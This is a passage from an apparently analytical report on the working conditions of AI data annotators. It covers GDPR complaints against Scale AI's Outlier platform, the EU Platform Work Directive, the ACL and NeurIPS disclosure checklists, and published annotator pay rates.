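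The need to catch account sellers is a reason to check identity when someone joins. It may also justify a check before an unusually large payment or after a login from a new country. noyb complains that Persona repeats the checks without explaining why. Without an explanation, workers can't judge whether a check is necessary. Scale can also keep the verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction with the company, subject to legal requirements. Catching account sellers doesn't obviously justify keeping the facial measurements of someone who left long ago.

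The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, so consent is a weak basis for these checks if people who refuse them lose paid work. Scale could let people choose another way to prove their identity, such as a video call with a member of staff.

### Consent to screen monitoring

Scale's screen-monitoring tool is separate from the web trackers. It can't record through the webcam or microphone, according to the notice, but its images of the screen may include private messages, other browser tabs or information about other people. Scale deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and can keep video for 90 days, with some exceptions.

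In its reply to the complaints, Scale emphasised that contributors opt into this tool and switch it on themselves. But in its notice, Scale explicitly doesn't rely on their consent under the GDPR. As Popular AI points out, it relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its business needs against people's rights. Clicking the browser's screen-sharing button gives the software technical permission to record, which is not the same as legal consent.

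Contributors who refuse the tool stay on Outlier and can work on projects that don't use it. How much that helps depends on how many such projects are available to them, as it did for Appen's content moderators.

### Unanswered requests

The complaint about access to personal data should be the easiest to resolve, because it depends mainly on when the workers sent their requests and whether Scale replied. It may also be the most useful to the workers. A worker with a suspended account could use her data to find out what the software flagged, and one claiming for unpaid training could use the activity logs to show how long it took.

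noyb has asked the regulators to investigate, consider fines and examine how Outlier assigns tasks. A fine would go to the state, so even a complete victory for noyb wouldn't by itself pay workers for unpaid hours or change their employment status.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers both employment status and automated management. It gave member states until December 2, 2026 to put its rules into national law. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, lists it with the GDPR among the laws that have made the EU a leader in digital rights for workers.

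People usually associate platform work with drivers and couriers. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* calls people who do small paid data tasks "the forgotten platform workers". It describes how a group of them took their grievances to a forum at the European Parliament in February 2024, during the campaign for the directive. The final directive covers work done entirely online. It applies to any platform that organises paid work by individuals in the EU for its customers and uses automated systems to monitor or make decisions about those workers, even if the company has no office in the EU. Outlier appears to fit that description, but the directive does not cover Remotasks workers in Kenya or Outlier workers in Argentina.

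The directive requires each country to presume that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her. The platform then has to prove otherwise. National law still decides what counts as control, so the same contributor might be an employee in one country and self-employed in another. Scale could point to the freedom to choose one's hours as evidence against control, while a worker could point to the screen images, the task assignments and the threat of suspension as evidence of it.

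The rules on automated management protect people whether or not they are employees:

- A person, not software alone, must make the decision to suspend or close an account.
- The platform must give written reasons for a suspension or a refusal to pay, at the latest on the day it takes effect.
- If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks.
- The platform can't collect data while she isn't working or offering to work, and can't process data about her emotional state or private conversations.

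The requirement for a human decision would most directly protect Outlier's European contributors against a false alarm from the monitoring software. The ban on processing private conversations could also be a problem for a tool that takes screenshots, although Scale might argue that it captures messages only by accident.

The directive is less strict about face checks. It bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching for her face in a database of other people's faces, but allows them to compare her face with her own ID if they have a legal basis under the GDPR. The dispute over Persona's repeated checks would therefore continue under the GDPR.

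The directive also sets no minimum rate for a task. A contributor who proves that she is an employee can claim whatever minimum wage and paid leave her country gives employees, and may be able to claim pay for compulsory training. If she remains self-employed, she gets an explanation when Scale refuses to pay her, but no guarantee that she will earn the minimum wage for accepted work, let alone for training. If her government has missed the deadline, she generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company and has to wait for the national law.

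## Conference checklists, laboratory standards and what papers disclose

Laws on platform work leave research teams to decide how much to pay per task, what to tell annotators and what to publish. Conferences have more influence over these decisions because researchers need their papers accepted.

Two sets of rules matter most for claim datasets. The first comes from ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review service of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology. Its *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced a checklist on responsible research for everyone who submits a paper. The second comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which also has a checklist and, according to its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), adopted a code of ethics in April 2023.

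### What authors have to report

| Subject | ACL checklist | NeurIPS code of ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full text, including any warnings about risks | No specific rule |
| Recruitment | The platform or group the annotators came from | No specific rule |
| Pay | The amount per task with bonuses, how the team estimated the time, and why the wage was fair | At least the minimum hourly rate where the work is done |
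| Consent | Whether and how people agreed to the use of their data | Explicit consent for data about real people, or an explanation |
| Ethics review | Whether a board approved the project or exempted it | The institution's own process, or an informal equivalent if it has none |
| Annotators' background | Basic demographic and geographic details | Evidence for any claim that the data are representative |

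The ACL checklist is about disclosure, while the NeurIPS code sets standards of conduct. A team that paid its annotators $1 an hour could complete the ACL checklist honestly, although it would have to explain why it considered the wage fair. The same team would break the NeurIPS code in any region with a higher minimum wage. The FEVEROUS team states that everyone earned more than the local minimum wage. If true, this would satisfy the NeurIPS pay rule, but it would leave most of the ACL question about pay unanswered.

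A team that hires through a contractor may not know whether it has complied with the NeurIPS rule, as the AVeriTeC team's experience with Appen showed.

The NeurIPS checklist also covers instructions, pay and ethics review, and ACL Rolling Review based its own largely on the 2021 version.

### What follows from a bad answer

ACL authors who answer "yes" must name the section that contains the information. Those who answer "no" must justify the omission or supply what is missing, and ACL Rolling Review promises not to reject a paper for a justified "no". A team could therefore write that its contractor wouldn't disclose the annotators' pay, and the paper would still go to review. This gives authors less reason to lie, but it also lets them leave out the pay without penalty.

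Authors who systematically leave relevant checklist questions without a section number or a justification face desk rejection, in which editors turn the paper down without a full review. An incomplete checklist isn't enough to trigger a full ethics review, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*.

Readers can now see the authors' checklist answers too. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that accepted papers at EMNLP, a major language-technology conference, and at later ACL conferences must include the completed checklist. Misleading answers could already lead to desk rejection, but reviewers usually cannot check what annotators earned. Once the answers are public, annotators and contractors can contradict them.

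NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist. Ethics reviewers read a submission only if someone on the program committee raises a concern during the technical review, and a sentence promising pay above the minimum wage is unlikely to prompt one. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to investigate breaches of its code of ethics even after publication, revoke a paper's published status and inform the researchers' institutions. NeurIPS also has an address for reporting violations, but annotators who work through a contractor may not know which paper used their labels.

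*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) compared policies with practice at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and in AI papers submitted to Springer journals. It found that AI researchers interpreted the guidance inconsistently and disclosed less than researchers in other fields that use crowdworkers. The paper came out two months after NeurIPS adopted its code, too early to measure the code's effect.

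### An audit of 2,667 annotation tasks

In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues measured how much papers from six ACL venues disclosed about human annotation between 2018 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "manual annotation" and "Prolific", and found 1,995 candidate papers, of which 1,603 described human annotation in enough detail to analyse. These papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks, each with its own instructions and data. For example, a paper has two tasks if one group writes questions and another rates a model's answers to them.

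Having people read all these papers would have been too expensive, so the team used a language model to extract the details. To test the method, 12 academics first coded 41 papers containing a total of 72 tasks, recording 26 details about each task. At least two people coded each paper independently, then settled their differences by discussion or with a third person's help. This manual coding cost about €6,300 in staff time. Running the chosen model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the large collection cost €8,300, or about €4 per candidate paper.

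| Comparison | Same answer | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 79.2% | 0.585 |
| The model with the agreed answers | 79.9% | 0.606 |
| The model with individual people's first answers | 74.8% | 0.602 |

The model was therefore roughly as reliable as another human coder, although human coders often disagreed. The test may also have been easier than processing the large collection, which included kinds of papers that the team left out of the test. The team excluded papers if the coders couldn't agree on how many tasks they contained, or if at least two coders thought a complex paper had more than three.

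Reliability also depended on which detail was being checked. The model's alpha was 0.68 for whether a paper reported pay, but 0.43 for whether it had released usable guidelines. People's alpha for guidelines was lower, at 0.33, probably because they had to judge whether someone else could repeat the work from the material provided.

The table gives the share of tasks for which papers reported each detail. The pay figures come from adding the counts that Kunilovskaya and colleagues published for the two periods.

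| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| How annotators were recruited | 87% | 92% | 90.4% |
| Usable guidelines | 20% | 40% | 34.1% |
| Training | 13% | 21% | 18.7% |
| Anything about pay, including that there was none | 37% | 63% | 56% |
| An amount of pay | 18% | 32% | 28% |

Papers usually disclose whether the annotators were students or crowdworkers, but not what they earned or how they were trained. They gave no amount for about a third of the tasks they described as paid. About 13% of all tasks were unpaid, including those in which researchers labelled their own data.

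A team may have trained its annotators well and paid them generously without mentioning either in its paper. The search terms favoured papers that emphasise human annotation in their titles or abstracts, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that the reporting rates may be too high for the field as a whole.

Papers reported more about annotation when it created a dataset than when it evaluated a model's output. Benchmarks are therefore among the better-documented uses of annotators, but few papers give enough detail to judge the pay.

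### How the score works

To compare years, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score:

reporting score = applicable details reported / applicable details

Ten details, including recruitment, training, guidelines, pay and the number of annotators, apply to every task. Others depend on the task. A paper isn't marked down for leaving out inter-annotator agreement if only one person labelled each item. Age, gender, nationality, country of residence and political orientation count only for subjective or social topics such as hate speech. If 12 details apply to a task and the paper reports nine of them, the task scores 0.75.

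Each detail has the same weight, so reporting the number of items raises a paper's score as much as reporting the pay. A paper that says only that "annotators were paid" also scores the same as one that gives an exact hourly rate, so FEVEROUS's single sentence on pay would get full credit for that detail. A high score is evidence that a paper covers many subjects, but not that it gives enough information on each one.

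### Did the 2022 checklist help?

The share of tasks with an amount of pay rose from 18% in the first four years to 32% in the next four, which might look like a success for the checklist. But reporting had already been improving before 2022. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore used an interrupted time series, which compares the scores after a change with a continuation of the earlier trend:

score = a + b × year + c × after + d × (year × after)

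"After" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 onwards. The slope before 2022 is *b*. If years are counted from 2022, *c* is the immediate jump in that year and *d* is the change in slope. A checklist would produce a large positive *c* if it quickly improved reporting and a positive *d* if it sped up later progress.

Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, modestly in 2022, and then more slowly than before. The team found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement.

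This doesn't show that the checklist failed, because progress might have stopped altogether without it. The earlier trend covers only four years and might not have continued. Some slowing was likely in any case, since a score can't exceed 1 and papers already reported recruitment for 87% of tasks before 2022.

The starting date is also uncertain. NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2021, and many researchers submit to both NeurIPS and ACL conferences, so some may have changed their habits before the ACL checklist arrived. Individual ACL conferences then moved to the shared review system at different times. If the effect was spread over several years, a test for a jump in 2022 could miss it.

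The changing mix of papers may be another explanation. Evaluations of model output, which tend to report less, became much more common after 2022. But the scores for dataset creation levelled off at about the same time, so the changing mix can't be the whole explanation. In separate analyses of the three largest venues, ACL and NAACL started well below EMNLP and caught up. This is consistent with the checklist raising the weaker venues to a common standard, though they were already catching up before it existed.

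The audit may also have missed some of the benefit. Authors who answered "no" could put the missing information on the form instead of in the paper. If the conference didn't publish the form, a team could have told reviewers what it paid annotators and still been counted as not reporting pay in an analysis of published papers.

A randomised trial would be a better test. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, so a conference could require a random half of its authors to report exact pay rates and then compare the two groups' published papers.

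### A doctor's salary as the yardstick

The ACL question about whether pay is adequate is hard to answer without a point of comparison. Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) used a public salary for this in *BANTMEDQA*, a benchmark of 1,804 medical questions from Facebook groups in Bangladesh. Ten qualified doctors answered the questions, and two other doctors had to approve each answer.

An entry-level government doctor will earn about 60,000 taka a month, including allowances, once the 2026 pay scale is fully in force. That is about 346 taka an hour for a 40-hour week.

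| Work | Pay | Average time | Hourly rate | Compared with government pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an answer | 20 taka | 2–3 minutes | 400–600 taka | 16–73% higher |
| Rate an answer | 5 taka | 1 minute | 300 taka | 13% lower |
| One answer and two ratings | 30 taka | 4–5 minutes | 360–450 taka | 4–30% higher |

The comparison is more useful than a statement that the doctors were paid fairly, partly because it shows how low the rate for ratings was. Ahmed and colleagues defend this rate on the grounds that the same doctors did both jobs and earned more than the government rate on average. That defence doesn't cover a doctor who only rated models' answers and so always received the lower rate. A doctor writing answers at 20 taka each also earned less than the government rate if each answer took more than about three and a half minutes.

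Comparing the pay with the minimum wage would have made it look better but would not have shown whether it was reasonable for a doctor. The choice of comparison matters for other expert benchmarks too, because few specialists would otherwise earn the minimum wage.

### Publishing a low rate

For *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) hired nine people, three each in India, Kenya and Nigeria, to label 9,600 YouTube comments about gender and other subjects. The paper gives the annotators' daily rates, which followed an institutional scale for short-term consultants.

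| Country | Daily rate | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| India | 400 rupees | $4.40 |
| Kenya | 1,360–1,808 shillings | $10.47–13.92 |
| Nigeria | 11,775 naira | $8.60 |

Koch and colleagues say they published the rates, rather than just stating that they had paid people, because a dataset's documentation should make annotators' labour and pay transparent. They don't compare the rates with local minimum wages or living costs, so readers have to judge whether $4.40 a day was adequate for university students and graduates in India. The published rates make that judgement possible, unlike AfriGuard's statement about the average daily wage.

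The reported working time may also be wrong. Each annotator labelled all 3,200 comments from her country, reportedly in 10 to 12 hours. That allows only 11 to 14 seconds to read a comment, often in a mixture of languages, decide whether it refers to gender, and judge its attitude. The time may come from an earlier version of the dataset, since one table in the paper still refers to 1,000 comments per country, which would allow 36 to 43 seconds for each. If the annotators were paid for 10 to 12 hours but the full job took three times as long, their real rate would be about a third of the published one.

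Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the project had no formal ethics review. They could answer "no" on the ACL checklist and explain why. The NeurIPS code would require them to have followed their institution's review process, if it had one.

### Laboratory standards and duties beyond pay

Companies that build AI models commission far more annotation than appears in conference papers. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and campaign groups, wrote guidance for AI companies on "data enrichment", the industry's term for work such as labelling data and judging models' answers. NeurIPS lists guidance on the subject as further reading in its code, but doesn't require authors to follow it.

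Google DeepMind worked with the Partnership on AI to put the guidance into practice and announced the result in 2022. The pay floor is the local living wage, which can be much higher than the minimum wage in the NeurIPS code. Around Appen's centre in the Philippines, the living wage was about twice the minimum wage. Teams must also run a pilot, choose suitable workers, and give them clear, tested instructions and a regular way to ask questions and give feedback. DeepMind added an internal review of projects.

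DeepMind and the Partnership on AI described this process themselves, so their account is weak evidence that every project follows it. An outside inspection like Fairwork's would test this much better.

Even a company that always paid a living wage would have other obligations to annotators. In *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), Shmueli, Fell and colleagues argued that language researchers had focused on pay and neglected the risks of the tasks themselves. Annotators may read disturbing text or reveal sensitive information about themselves. Higher pay doesn't remove these risks or replace informed consent.

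The BanTMedQA team dealt with some of these risks separately from pay. Before the doctors started, the team told them that they would read real patients' posts, that some could be distressing, and how their answers would be used and released. The doctors could skip any question or leave the project and still be paid for the work they had completed. None of the three safety datasets discussed earlier reports a promise to pay annotators who withdrew. But the BanTMedQA doctors earned 20 taka for each question they answered, so they lost that payment if they skipped a distressing one.
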